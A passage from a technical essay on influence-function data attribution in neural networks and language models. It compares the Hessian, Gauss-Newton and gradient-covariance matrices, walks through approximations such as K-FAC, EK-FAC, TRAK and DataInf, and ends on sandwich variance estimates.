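| How often the favoured label is right | Average squared error (in C) | Variance the model expects (in G) | Average error (in R) |
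|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, as predicted | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 100%, as on memorised data | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | −0.01 |
| 90%, as when overconfident | 0.0981 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |

C falls to about a hundredth of G on data the network has memorised. It is about ten times G where the network is overconfident, as it may be on new data. Li and colleagues measured C on training data. Thomas and colleagues used test data for at least part of their work, which may explain why their C was larger.

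A later paper, *FIT* (Zandonati, Pol and colleagues, 2022), sought a fast-to-compute measure of how sensitive each part of an image network is to rounding its weights. It compared the traces of H and C, which are the sums of their diagonal entries. In four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the traces were very similar block by block, though in one network only up to a constant factor. This similarity does not show that C can replace H in influence scores, because the scores depend on the inverse of the matrix, and matrices with the same trace can have different inverses. For example, diagonal matrices with entries (5, 5) and (1, 9) have the same trace, but their inverses have diagonal entries (0.2, 0.2) and (1, 0.11).

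None of these studies measured how the substitution affects influence scores. Hong and colleagues did, using networks small enough that they could compute H and retrain many times. They trained networks with smooth units on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, computed influence scores with H, with G and with three approximations to G that required successively less computation, and compared the methods by linear datamodeling score. Each setting took about 5,000 retrainings. H did at least as well as G, and G did better than the three approximations.

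For an eight-layer network, they broke down the total drop in linear datamodeling score between H and K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation that needs the least computation. Replacing H with G accounted for 72% of that drop after 10 passes through the data, 19% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. (They describe the first figure as a drop in percentage points, but the column adds up to 100, so these are shares.) The share also varied with depth, though not steadily. After 100 passes, it was 12% for a one-layer network, 40% for four layers and 19% for eight.

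The large effect after 10 passes comes mostly from unfinished training. The errors had not yet had time to shrink or cancel, and they would have been large even if some setting of the parameters reproduced the data perfectly. R depends on the errors at the current parameters, so it can be large either because the family does not contain the truth or because training has not yet found it. The small effect after 1,000 passes is reassuring about G, but Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to larger models or to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

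Steps based on G often train a network better than steps based on H. *Error whitening* (2026) argues that this is because G, unlike H, projects the desired change in the outputs onto the changes that the parameters can produce. If so, G's success in training large models is weak evidence that it approximates H well, though it is sometimes taken as such. An influence score is meant to measure how the actual minimum responds to a change in the training data, and the exact formula for that response contains H, so a matrix that gives better training steps than H does not thereby give more accurate scores.

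### Is the gap small in language models?

Researchers give different reasons for dropping R from a language model's Hessian. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) drops it because G never has negative curvature, which makes G a natural choice for a matrix that has to be inverted. This is a good practical reason, but it is unrelated to the size of R. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026), which uses curvature to combine language models, argues that R should be small compared with G because the prediction error on each token is small near a well-trained solution.

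Even a perfect model makes large errors on single tokens of ordinary text. Many words could follow "She walked into the", and the model might give none of them more than a 10% chance, so the error on whichever word comes next would be at least 0.9 in size. Training can't remove this uncertainty because it comes from the language itself. The error bound that Kunstner and colleagues prove for G is therefore of little help here, since it adds up the absolute sizes of the errors and ignores any cancellation.

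With softmax, small errors do not guarantee that R is small relative to G. In the table of confident predictions, the row for memorised data has an average error of 0.01 in R and a variance of 0.0099 in G. Both numbers shrink at the same rate as the model grows more certain of the right answer, so the relative size of R and G depends on how the first and second derivatives of the outputs compare. The gap did close in the late training runs of Hong and colleagues, possibly because a network that becomes confident by enlarging its weights increases JᵀJ faster than the second derivatives. With squared error, R does become small relative to G as the errors shrink, because G does not depend on them.

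#### Calibration

A better argument for dropping R is that errors may cancel. A model is calibrated if, for example, tokens it gives a 70% chance follow 70% of the time. Its errors on those predictions then average to zero. If language models are calibrated, R may average out too, even though individual errors stay large.

Theory gives a reason to expect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves that a language model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain family of simple adjustments to its probabilities would lower its expected loss. Likewise, the model is nearly calibrated when these adjustments could lower the loss only slightly, and vice versa. A model flexible enough to make the adjustments, and trained to minimise loss, should therefore end up nearly calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument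 with a single adjustment, which scales up all probabilities above a threshold. It also reprints OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 (2023), which was well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. According to the paper, researchers often find such base models calibrated, but later reinforcement learning may make them less calibrated.

Calibration is weaker than what R requires, however. It lets errors cancel across all the contexts that share a predicted probability. R first multiplies each error by the second derivatives at its own context, and these can differ. Suppose a model with a single output gives a certain token a 70% chance in two equally common kinds of context, and the token actually follows 90% of the time in one kind and 50% in the other. The model is perfectly calibrated, with average errors of −0.2 and 0.2. Let the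 output have first derivative 1 in both kinds of context, and second derivative 1 in the first kind and 3 in the second. Then:

- G = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- C = 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- R = ½(−0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) = 0.2, so H = 0.41.

The average gradient is zero, so this is a minimum, but scores computed with G would be almost twice as large as they should be. Comparing G with C is far easier in a large model than computing H, but it would not have revealed this error because G and C agree exactly.

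The condition for R to be zero has the same form as the calibration theorem. If we add a small multiple of some function v(x) directly to the outputs, the expected loss changes at a rate equal to the average of the errors times v. When v is the second derivative of the outputs with respect to parameters i and j, this rate is the entry of R in row i and column j. So R is zero when no adjustment of the outputs along these second derivatives would lower the loss. Training guarantees this only for adjustments along the first derivatives, which are the ones that changing the parameters can produce.

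In the exponential fit, the first derivative at θ = 0 is x and the second is x². The errors −2 and 1 cancel when multiplied by x, but add up to 2 when multiplied by x², and this sum is R. Another parameter that could move the predictions in proportion to x² would have removed the mismatch. A large network has many parameters, so much of its second derivatives may be close to combinations of its first derivatives. This is a plausible reason to expect a small R in a large pretrained model, but R would still have to be measured. Calibration charts don't measure it, because they group contexts by predicted probability instead of by second derivatives. Even a small R can matter, because inverting a matrix magnifies the directions where the curvature is weak.

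*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines a different kind of calibration, namely whether the uncertainty in the text a model generates matches its loss on real text. A model may drift as it conditions on its own output, but this drift does not affect H, G and C when they are computed token by token, because all three then average over real contexts.

#### Tokens and documents

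C has a further problem in language models, where the training example being scored is usually a whole document. The document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so ∇L∇Lᵀ contains products between different tokens' gradients as well as the product of each token's gradient with itself. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the products between different tokens average to zero, because nothing earlier in the document predicts the error on the next token.

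Misspecification can make errors within a document correlated. A model that handles legal Latin badly, for example, may make similar errors throughout a contract. If 100 tokens each contributed the same gradient g, the document's contribution to C would be 100² ggᵀ, while a token-by-token calculation would give 100 ggᵀ. C computed from documents can therefore be much larger than C computed from tokens, even if the model looks calibrated on individual tokens. H has no such cross products, because the second derivative of a sum is the sum of the second derivatives.

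#### Fine-tuning for many epochs

Cancellation requires the model's errors on its training text to behave like its errors on new text. This is a fair assumption for pretraining when the model sees most of its text only once or a few times. But in fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, sometimes for many epochs (passes through the data), and the model can then almost memorize the labels. It may assign 99% probability to a reply's next word because it has seen that reply ten times, rather than because 99% of good replies continue that way.

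The training errors then all have the same sign, as in the row for memorised data, because the model always gives the correct token a probability slightly below 1. They therefore do not cancel, and R can shrink only as fast as the errors and second derivatives allow. C is more certain to collapse. Kunstner and colleagues warn that if a model can fit its training labels almost perfectly, its individual gradients, and hence C, will be close to zero at the minimum, while the Hessian will generally not be zero. Li and colleagues observed this in their small networks.

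Unless damping hides the problem, inverting such a C inflates the scores unevenly. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 900 replies the model has memorised and 100 that it still gets wrong, and the two groups affect different parameters. In the directions that the memorised replies affect, C will be far too small compared with H, so scores based on C will exaggerate those replies' importance relative to the others. This would happen even if the model family contained the true distribution of replies, because once a model has memorised its labels, its probabilities no longer match how often each reply occurs.

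## How curvature is approximated in large language models

The examples in the last section had one or two parameters, so inverting H was simple arithmetic. In a real network, H has one row and one column for every parameter. For the 810-million-parameter model, the smallest that Grosse and colleagues studied, H would have about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries and take up 2.6 million terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting it by standard methods would take roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the cube of the number of parameters. For the 52-billion-parameter model, H would have about 4,100 times as many entries.

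An influence score multiplies the query gradient, an inverse curvature matrix and a training gradient, and it can be computed without forming the inverse itself. Let M be the curvature matrix a method uses. The method first computes s = M⁻¹∇f for the query, then scores each training example z as −sᵀ∇L(z). Computing s is the hard step, but it happens only once per query, and each training example adds only its own gradient and a dot product.

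Methods differ in which matrix they use for M and how they compute s. Both choices introduce errors, but misspecification mainly affects the errors from the choice of matrix and has little to do with the solver's accuracy.

### Iterative solvers

An iterative solver never writes M down. It needs only products of M with a vector, each of which costs about as much as a gradient or somewhat more. Koh and Liang used a solver called LiSSA, which starts from r₀ = v, where v is the query gradient, and repeats

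rⱼ = v + (I − α(M + λI)) rⱼ₋₁.

Here λ is the damping and α is a small step size. Once r stops changing, the equation reduces to α(M + λI)r = v, so αr is the required (M + λI)⁻¹v. Each step can estimate M from a small random batch of training examples.

The number of steps LiSSA needs depends on how much the curvature varies between directions. In a direction with curvature h, damping included, LiSSA adds up the series 1 + (1 − αh) + (1 − αh)² + …, which converges to 1/(αh). If α is 1 and the steepest direction has curvature 1, the sum for that direction is exact after one term. If the flattest direction has curvature 0.001, its sum should reach 1,000, but it is only 95 after 100 terms and 632 after 1,000.

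Stopping after 100 terms therefore gives the same answer as raising the flat direction's curvature from 0.001 to about 0.0105. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this implicit damping in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. Stopping early adds damping, mostly in the flat directions, without the researcher choosing how much.

Conjugate gradient, another iterative solver, is a common choice for large systems of equations, but it works poorly with small random batches and normally uses the whole training set at every step. Wei and colleagues found it too slow to run on either a network that classifies small photographs or BERT, an early language model.

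Both solvers can use either H or G, but LiSSA can fail with H because a network's Hessian may have negative curvature. If h + λ is negative in some direction, the factor 1 − α(h + λ) is greater than 1 and the terms grow instead of shrinking. This may be why Wei and colleagues found that LiSSA predicted the effects of further training consistently worse with H than with G. Hong and colleagues, who decomposed the matrices directly instead of iterating, found H at least as good as G. The two studies used different measures, but LiSSA's poor result with H may still be due more to the solver than to the matrix.

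### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Another approach replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) does this by using the structure of gradients within a layer.

Suppose a layer receives M input numbers, called activations, and multiplies them by a grid of weights to produce P output numbers. Let aᵢ be the i-th activation, and sⱼ the derivative of the loss with respect to the j-th output. The gradient for the weight joining them is then aᵢsⱼ. Each entry of G within the layer is the average of a product aᵢsⱼaₖsₗ, taken over training inputs and over labels drawn from the model. K-FAC simplifies this in two ways:

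1. It sets every entry of G that links two different layers to zero, so that one can invert each layer's block separately.
2. Within a layer, it replaces the average of aᵢaₖsⱼsₗ with the average of aᵢaₖ times the average of sⱼsₗ, as if activations and derivatives were independent.

Let A be the matrix of averages of aᵢaₖ and S the matrix of averages of sⱼsₗ. The layer's block is then the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, and its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹⁶ entries, while A and S have 10⁸ each.

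The independence assumption can make K-FAC underestimate or overestimate curvature, even in a layer with a single weight. Suppose a² is 9 on half the data and 1 on the other half, and so is s². If the large values occur together, the correct average of a²s² is 41. If each large value occurs with a small one, the correct average is 9. K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of a² and s², so it gives 5 × 5 = 25 in both cases.

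EK-FAC corrects this by remeasuring some of the curvature. It combines the main directions (eigenvectors) of A and S into directions for the whole block, then records the average squared gradient along each. In the single-weight example, this restores the 41 or the 9. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions, so it remains wrong wherever the block's true main directions do not have this product form. Damping only requires adding λ to each measured value.

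Grosse and colleagues adapted EK-FAC to language models. They gave the model real text as input but drew the next-token labels from its own probabilities, so the target is G and not C. They also had to account for correlation between the gradients of different tokens, which enlarges a sequence's contribution to the matrix, as in the legal Latin example. This correlation probably varies by direction. They suggest that directions related to grammar might be nearly independent across tokens, while those related to a text's topic would be correlated over long stretches. They therefore fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the size of each direction using the gradient of the whole sequence.

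EK-FAC still needs M/P + P/M + 1 times as much memory as the weights of a layer with M inputs and P outputs, or three times as much when M and P are equal. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues divided the matrices within each layer into smaller blocks. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed.

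All of these simplifications would cause errors even in a language model whose probabilities were exactly right, because it would still have attention weights and its layers would still interact.

EK-FAC also doesn't speed up the computation of training gradients, which takes about as much work for a whole pretraining corpus as pretraining did. For some queries, Grosse and colleagues searched only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They acknowledged that this would miss some of the most interesting cases, in which a sequence influences the query through an abstract connection but shares few words with it.

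### Compressing the gradients

TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar shorten every gradient from d numbers, one per parameter, to a much smaller number k, which makes the curvature matrix only k by k and small enough to invert directly. A common way to shorten a gradient is random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix and roughly preserves dot products. Wang and colleagues mention that such methods use random projection and projection onto principal components, the directions in which gradients vary most.

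#### TRAK

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the linear datamodeling score, uses gradients of a model output where most methods use gradients of the loss. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that label. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Approximate the output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values, with gradient gᵢ for training example i.
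2. Compress each gᵢ to a vector φᵢ of length k, and do the same to the query's gradient to get φ.
3. Compute the score as ℓᵢ φᵀ(Σⱼφⱼφⱼᵀ)⁻¹φᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its output.
4. Average the scores over several trained models, and shrink small scores to zero.

TRAK's matrix in step 3 differs from H, G and C even before compression. The loss gradient of an example is −(1 − p) times gᵢ, so the example contributes (1 − p)²gᵢgᵢᵀ to C but gᵢgᵢᵀ to TRAK's uncompressed matrix. When a model has memorised its labels and p is near 1, C therefore shrinks towards zero, while TRAK's matrix does not.

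With two possible labels, example i's contribution to G is p(1 − p)gᵢgᵢᵀ, so TRAK's matrix is G without the weights p(1 − p). Switching the label reverses the sign of gᵢ but leaves gᵢgᵢᵀ unchanged, so the labels don't affect TRAK's matrix. With more than two possible labels, the labels do affect it, because each example's real label determines which log-odds TRAK differentiates.

Park and colleagues found that leaving out the weights had little effect on performance, but it can matter when a model is much more certain about some examples than others. For example, suppose a logistic regression has one parameter for each of two groups of 100 examples, with 50 positive labels in the first group and 99 in the second. Adding one positive example to the first group raises its log-odds by log(51/50), or 0.020. Adding one to the second raises its log-odds by log(100/99), or 0.010. The first added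 example therefore has about twice the influence of the second on a query that sums the two log-odds. G reproduces that ratio, but without the weights the ratio is 50 to 1. The model in this example is correctly specified, so misspecification doesn't cause the error.

#### TrackStar and DataInf

According to Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar returns to gradients of the loss with real labels. It computes the second-moment matrix of the compressed gradients block by block, which gives a compressed form of C, and includes gradients from both the queries and the training examples. It also rescales gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones don't dominate, but this removes information about the size of each example's effect. If two examples pull the parameters in the same direction and one gradient is a hundred times longer, removing that example should have about a hundred times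 the effect, yet after rescaling the two examples get the same score.

DataInf is not a projection method, but it also uses C. The correct procedure is to average ∇L∇Lᵀ over the training set, add λI and invert. DataInf adds λI to each example's matrix, inverts each one and then averages the inverses. This is quick, because each example's inverse has a simple formula:

(∇L∇Lᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − ∇L∇Lᵀ/(λ + |∇L|²)).

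Averaging gives the identity divided by λ, minus a correction. In any direction, the fractional size of the correction is at most the average squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradients. In a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, most of these cosines are likely to be tiny, so DataInf should behave almost as if it had no curvature matrix. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between DataInf's scores and those from plain gradient similarity was typically above 0.95.

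#### Gradient similarity

Plain gradient similarity sets M to the identity and takes the dot product of the query and training gradients, or the cosine of the angle between them. It is the limit of heavy damping, since (G + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ when λ is much larger than every curvature in G. Increasing the damping on any G-based method therefore moves its ranking towards that of gradient similarity. Differentiating through the entire training run also avoids the need for a curvature matrix. MAGIC does this, but it needs a separate pass through training for every query. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*.

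### Which methods need a true model

| Method | Matrix | Labels used in the matrix | Damping or normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, conjugate gradient | H or G | Real labels for H; none needed for G with softmax outputs | λ, plus implicit damping if stopped early |
| K-FAC | G, one layer at a time, as a Kronecker product | Drawn from the model | λ |
| EK-FAC | The same, with measured eigenvalues | Drawn from the model | λ added to each eigenvalue |
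| TRAK | Second moment of output gradients, compressed | Real labels, which select the output | No damping |
| TrackStar | C, compressed and combined with the same matrix for queries | Real labels | Gradients scaled to unit length |
| DataInf | C, one layer at a time, inverted before averaging | Real labels | λ |
| Gradient similarity | Identity | None | Unit length in the cosine version |

An iterative solver applied to H is the only method whose choice of matrix doesn't rely on the model being true. Any method that uses G assumes that R, the part of H that G omits, is small. A true model can make R small, but R can also be small for other reasons, so EK-FAC depends less on the model being true than a reader of the classical theory might expect.

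TrackStar and DataInf require further assumptions, because C is also sensitive to the spread of the errors and to memorised labels. TRAK's linear approximation discards R, as G does, but it also omits weights, which would not be justified even if the model were correct. Gradient similarity does not assume a correct model, but it replaces H with the identity, which would be a poor substitute even if the model were perfect.

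### Measuring the loss at each step

Digit experiments provide the most direct evidence of how much each simplification reduces accuracy. In these experiments, Hong and colleagues approximated G in three ways, by separating its layers, by using EK-FAC and by using K-FAC. To measure the linear datamodeling score, they trained on 100 random halves of the data, with 50 seeds for each half.

They also measured the error in the inverse itself. They multiplied a training gradient v by the approximate inverse and then by H, and recorded how far the result was from v. They discarded every direction with curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value instead of using damping, which would have made the methods harder to compare.

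The table gives each step's share of the total increase in error and of the total drop in linear datamodeling score from H to K-FAC. The network has eight layers of 16 units.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Score drop, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | Score drop, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Score drop, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H to G | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
| Separating the layers | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
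| Kronecker directions (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality. Their figures largely support the claim about error. In their tests of eight combinations of training time, depth and width, the eigenvalues caused more than half of the error in five and were the largest single source in six. The claim about attribution quality is harder to defend, because the eigenvalues never caused more than 46% of the drop in linear datamodeling score and were the largest cause in only two combinations. Correcting the eigenvalues is worthwhile, but the other steps caused most of the loss in these tests.

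The correction may matter even less in some language models. Sindlinger and colleagues found that it brought no clear improvement in GPT-2-type models with compressed gradients, and they used K-FAC without it.

The table also shows that average error in the inverse poorly predicts how much the scores worsen. After 10 epochs, replacing H with G added little of the error but caused most of the drop. After 1,000 epochs, separating the layers added 8% of the error and caused almost half of the drop, although the methods differed less by then, so the total drop was smaller.

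Of these steps, only replacing H with G depends for its accuracy on whether the model is correctly specified. After 1,000 epochs, almost all of the drop came from the other steps, which would also distort the scores of a correctly specified model. This experiment cannot establish that misspecification hardly matters, because a network trained for 1,000 epochs on 1,617 images may fit nearly all its labels. That would shrink the errors that make up R, whereas a language model in pretraining keeps making large errors. Hong and colleagues also tested no transformers and did not compare a model family that contains the true distribution with one that does not.

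### Refining EK-FAC's answer

If much of the lost accuracy comes from a crude inverse, more computation should recover it. ASTRA, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative solver. The first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer. ASTRA then multiplies that answer by G + λI, subtracts the result from the query gradient, applies the EK-FAC inverse to the difference, and adds this correction to the answer.

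For example, suppose that in a single direction G + λI equals 2, EK-FAC estimates it as 2.5, and the query gradient is 10. The exact answer is 10/2 = 5, but EK-FAC gives 10/2.5 = 4. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, which is 2 less than the query gradient, so the correction is 2/2.5 = 0.8 and the new answer is 4.8. The next step gives 4.96. Each step divides the error by five, although the curvature estimate stays the same. In a network, ASTRA took hundreds of iterations, while plain LiSSA may take thousands.

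Wang and colleagues report linear datamodeling scores of around 0.5 in many settings, often rising to 0.6 when they averaged scores over several trained models. On a convolutional network, a type of image model that EK-FAC handles poorly, the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Part of this gain may come from the averaging, although averaging also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. When they restricted the calculation to directions with different levels of curvature, they found that the flat directions, which an iterative solver gets wrong if it stops early, were essential for good scores.

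This is good evidence that inaccurate inversion was making influence scores worse. It is much weaker evidence about misspecification, because ASTRA converges to the inverse of G + λI. If R is large, more iterations bring the scores closer to the wrong values. Scores based on an accurate inverse still fall well short of 1, but this doesn't settle whether misspecification is responsible, since seed noise alone can lower the result.

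### What TRAK gets right and wrong

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically where TRAK's errors arise by comparing its scores with the exact effect of leaving out a training example. They consider two extreme cases, a query identical to the training example and a query unrelated to the whole training set. Let b be the length of the true parameter vector, which they expect to be large, and n the number of training examples. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the exact effect is of order b²/n for the identical query and at most of order b/n for the unrelated one.

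They then analyse TRAK's approximations in turn:

- Treating the output as linear in the parameters causes an error as large as the effect itself, in both cases.
- A formula that approximates the removal of an example adds a much smaller error, which becomes negligible as n grows.
- Compressing gradients from d numbers to k shrinks the score by a factor of about k/d for an identical query, but only by about √(k/d) for an unrelated one.

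TRAK's scores don't reliably measure how much influence an example has, and their exact ranking can differ considerably from the true one. But before compression, an example identical to the query scores about b times higher than an unrelated example, so TRAK can pick out the examples with the most influence. Compression reduces this ratio to about b√(k/d), which stays well above 1 only if k is much larger than d/b².

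Tong and colleagues checked this on a three-class problem with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of absolute scores among identical queries by the 95th percentile among unrelated ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are well separated.

| Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | 1.66 |
| After linear approximation | 1.49 |
| After removal formula | 1.49 |
| TRAK with k at 75% of d | 1.42 |
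| TRAK with k at 50% of d | 1.11 |
| TRAK with k at 25% of d | 0.89 |
| TRAK with k at 10% of d | 0.42 |

The linear approximation made the scores of identical queries 60% to 80% too large at these percentiles, but the groups still did not overlap. Compression to a quarter of the original length made the groups overlap.

Language models need far more compression than this. Compressing a billion parameters to 10,000 numbers gives k/d = 0.00001, and b would then have to be well above 300 for the gap to remain. The figure of 300 is only a rough guide, because the main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples.

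The theorems also assume that the data come from the model itself, with some true parameter vector. Linear approximation and compression therefore cause errors even when the model is correctly specified. Tong and colleagues report qualitatively similar results on a standard set of photographs, where this assumption may well be false, but one cannot tell from real photographs how much of the error comes from misspecification. Their simulation generates data from a known model, so one could extend it by fitting a second, smaller family that cannot reproduce the data and measuring whether each of TRAK's steps introduces more error than before.

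## Robust variance estimates and their link to influence scores

Statisticians used influence functions to estimate variances decades before anyone used them to explain neural networks. The resulting estimate, called the sandwich variance, measures how much a fitted quantity would vary from sample to sample, and it is valid in large samples even if the model is misspecified. It uses the same gradients and inverse Hessian as an influence score, so any error that K-FAC or TRAK introduces into the scores also affects a variance computed from them.

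### From scores to a variance

The training set is one sample from P, and another sample would have produced different parameters and a different value of the query measure f. To estimate how different, we can treat the training set as a slight distortion of P that puts weight 1/n on each of its n examples and none anywhere else. The influence function gives the rate at which f responds to extra weight on a single example. Adding up these responses gives

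f(θ̂) − f(θ*) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ψ(zᵢ), where ψ(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The expected gradient is zero at θ*, so ψ averages to zero under P. If the examples are independent draws, the variance of the average is the variance of a single ψ divided by n:

Var f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) E_P[ψ(z)²] = (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ C H⁻¹ ∇f.

This is the sandwich variance, with H⁻¹ as the bread and C as the meat. C belongs here because it measures how much the gradients vary in the real data, though it was a poor replacement for H in an influence score.

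Nobody knows θ* or P, so in practice one uses θ̂ and averages over the training set. With ψᵢ now the ordinary influence score of example i on the query, the estimate becomes

V = (1/n²) Σᵢ ψᵢ².

The infinitesimal jackknife variance estimate, which Jaeckel proposed in 1972, is the sum of the squared influence scores on a query, divided by n squared. According to *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Peng, Mentch and Stefanski, 2021), it coincides with the delta method and a method based on Hampel's influence curve, although each of the three had a different motivation.

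In the bus queue example, the nine short waits each have a score of −2 on the fitted average, and the long wait has a score of 18. The squared scores add up to 360. Dividing by 100 gives a variance of 3.6 and so a standard error of 1.9 minutes. The textbook standard error given earlier was 2 minutes, because it divides by n − 1 in one place where the infinitesimal jackknife divides by n. Assuming the bell curve's variance of 1 gave a standard error of 0.3 minutes.

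Peng and colleagues identify two approximations in the derivation. One treats f as a linear function of the data distribution, and the other uses derivatives computed at the training set instead of at P. Both can fail in small samples or for very curved functions, but neither requires the model family to contain P.

If the family contains P, then H = C and the sandwich reduces to ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f/n, the variance that assumes the model is correct. This assumption is easy to miss when simplifying. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (Ghosal, Zhou and Hooker, 2022) writes out the sum of squares for a prediction and then reduces it to a single inverse Hessian. That reduction requires the information matrix equality, H = C, so only the sum of squares protects against a false model.

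### Two groups with different noise

The sandwich corrects the variance estimate in the regression with two equally common groups, whose labels have variances of 1 and 9. Both diagonal entries of H are 1/2, and those of C are 1/2 and 9/2. For the query (0, 1), which asks for the second group's mean, n times the sandwich variance is 2 × 9/2 × 2 = 18. This is correct because the second group has n/2 examples, so the variance of its mean is 9 ÷ (n/2) = 18/n.

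A common alternative is to estimate one noise level for the whole dataset. The average squared residual is 5, and the pooled-noise formula multiplies it by H⁻¹.

| Query | n × variance, sandwich | n × variance, pooled noise | n × variance, trusting the model's variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), mean of the first group | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| (0, 1), mean of the second group | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| (1, 1), sum of the two means | 20 | 20 | 4 |

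The pooled formula gives five times the correct variance for the quiet group and just over half the correct variance for the noisy one. A nominal 95% interval for the noisy group's mean would contain the true mean only about 86% of the time. The errors cancel for the sum of the two means, so checking the formula only on that query would not reveal them.

### How errors in the scores pass into the variance

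The infinitesimal jackknife squares the scores, so it also squares any error in their scale. In the two-group example, replacing H with C made the scores of second-group examples nine times too small. The resulting variance for the second group's mean is 81 times too small, 0.22 instead of 18 in the table's units.

Replacing H with G changes nothing there, since the two are equal. But in the exponential fit, G made every score 40% too large, which would make the variance 96% too large. So a sandwich estimate with G as its bread protects against a wrong assumption about noise, but in a nonlinear model it does not fully protect against a wrong mean. People call both versions "robust", but for a neural network, usually only the one with G is feasible to compute.

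Random errors in the scores also inflate the variance estimate. Independent errors tend to cancel in a sum of many scores, but the estimate uses squared scores, and squared errors add up. If each score has an independent error half as large as the typical score, the estimate is 25% too high. Damping lowers the estimate because it shrinks scores in directions of low curvature.

Estimating variance therefore requires scores of the right size, which ranking does not. If every score is ten times too small, the linear datamodeling score is unchanged but the variance estimate is a hundred times too small. TrackStar rescales gradients, which also discards magnitudes that the variance estimate depends on.

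Summing the scores for a query is a partial check that requires no retraining. At a minimum of the training loss, the training examples' gradients sum to zero, so the scores should too. If they do not, training has not reached a minimum or the gradients omit a penalty term. Scores that pass can still have the wrong scale, since multiplying them all by ten leaves a sum of zero unchanged.

### Leverage and the HC3 correction

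A fitted model lies closer to its own training labels than it would to new labels at the same inputs, so training residuals are too small, and a variance built from them tends to be too small as well. Leverage measures the problem. In least squares, the leverage of example i is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ,

which is how far the prediction at xᵢ moves when the label there rises by 1. If we delete the example and refit, its residual grows from eᵢ to exactly eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The HC3 estimate, which James MacKinnon and Halbert White published in 1985, puts these leave-one-out residuals into the sandwich in place of the ordinary ones.

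The three points on the parabola show how large the correction can be. With inputs −1, 0 and 1, the fitted line is flat at 2/3, and the point (1, 1) has a residual of 1/3 and a leverage of 5/6. Dividing the residual by 1 − 5/6 gives 2, which matches the error after the point is removed, when the prediction there falls to −1 and the label is 1. The actual drop in the prediction was 5/3, six times the 5/18 estimated from the influence score, because 1/(1 − 5/6) = 6.

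Leverages in unpenalised least squares add up to the number of fitted coefficients, so they are small when examples greatly outnumber coefficients. The bus queue example has one coefficient and ten waits, each with a leverage of 1/10. HC3 raises the variance estimate from 3.6 to 4.4, slightly above the textbook 4.

When a model has memorised its training set, C is close to zero and the plain sandwich estimate shows almost no uncertainty, even though a different sample might have produced a very different model. HC3 is meant to correct this, but when the leverages are close to 1 it divides one tiny number by another.

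### Extending the estimates to deep networks

Nodet and George extend both the pooled-noise formula and HC3 to neural networks. They treat the network as linear in its parameters near the trained values, so the gradient of the output at each input replaces the input vector x. In the linear formulas, the sum of the outer products of these gradients, plus a penalty λ, replaces XᵀX. For squared error, that sum is G up to a constant factor. The bread is therefore G plus damping, and the method drops R, the part of H that reflects the network's own curvature.

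Both the bread and the meat are too large to store, so the method approximates each with EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation from the previous section. It uses the same main directions for both matrices, although their true directions differ, and remeasures only the meat's size along each. The variance at a test input is then a weighted sum of squares, Σₖ dₖgₖ²/(sₖ + λ)², where gₖ is the component of the output gradient along direction k, and sₖ and dₖ are the sizes of the bread and the meat along that direction.

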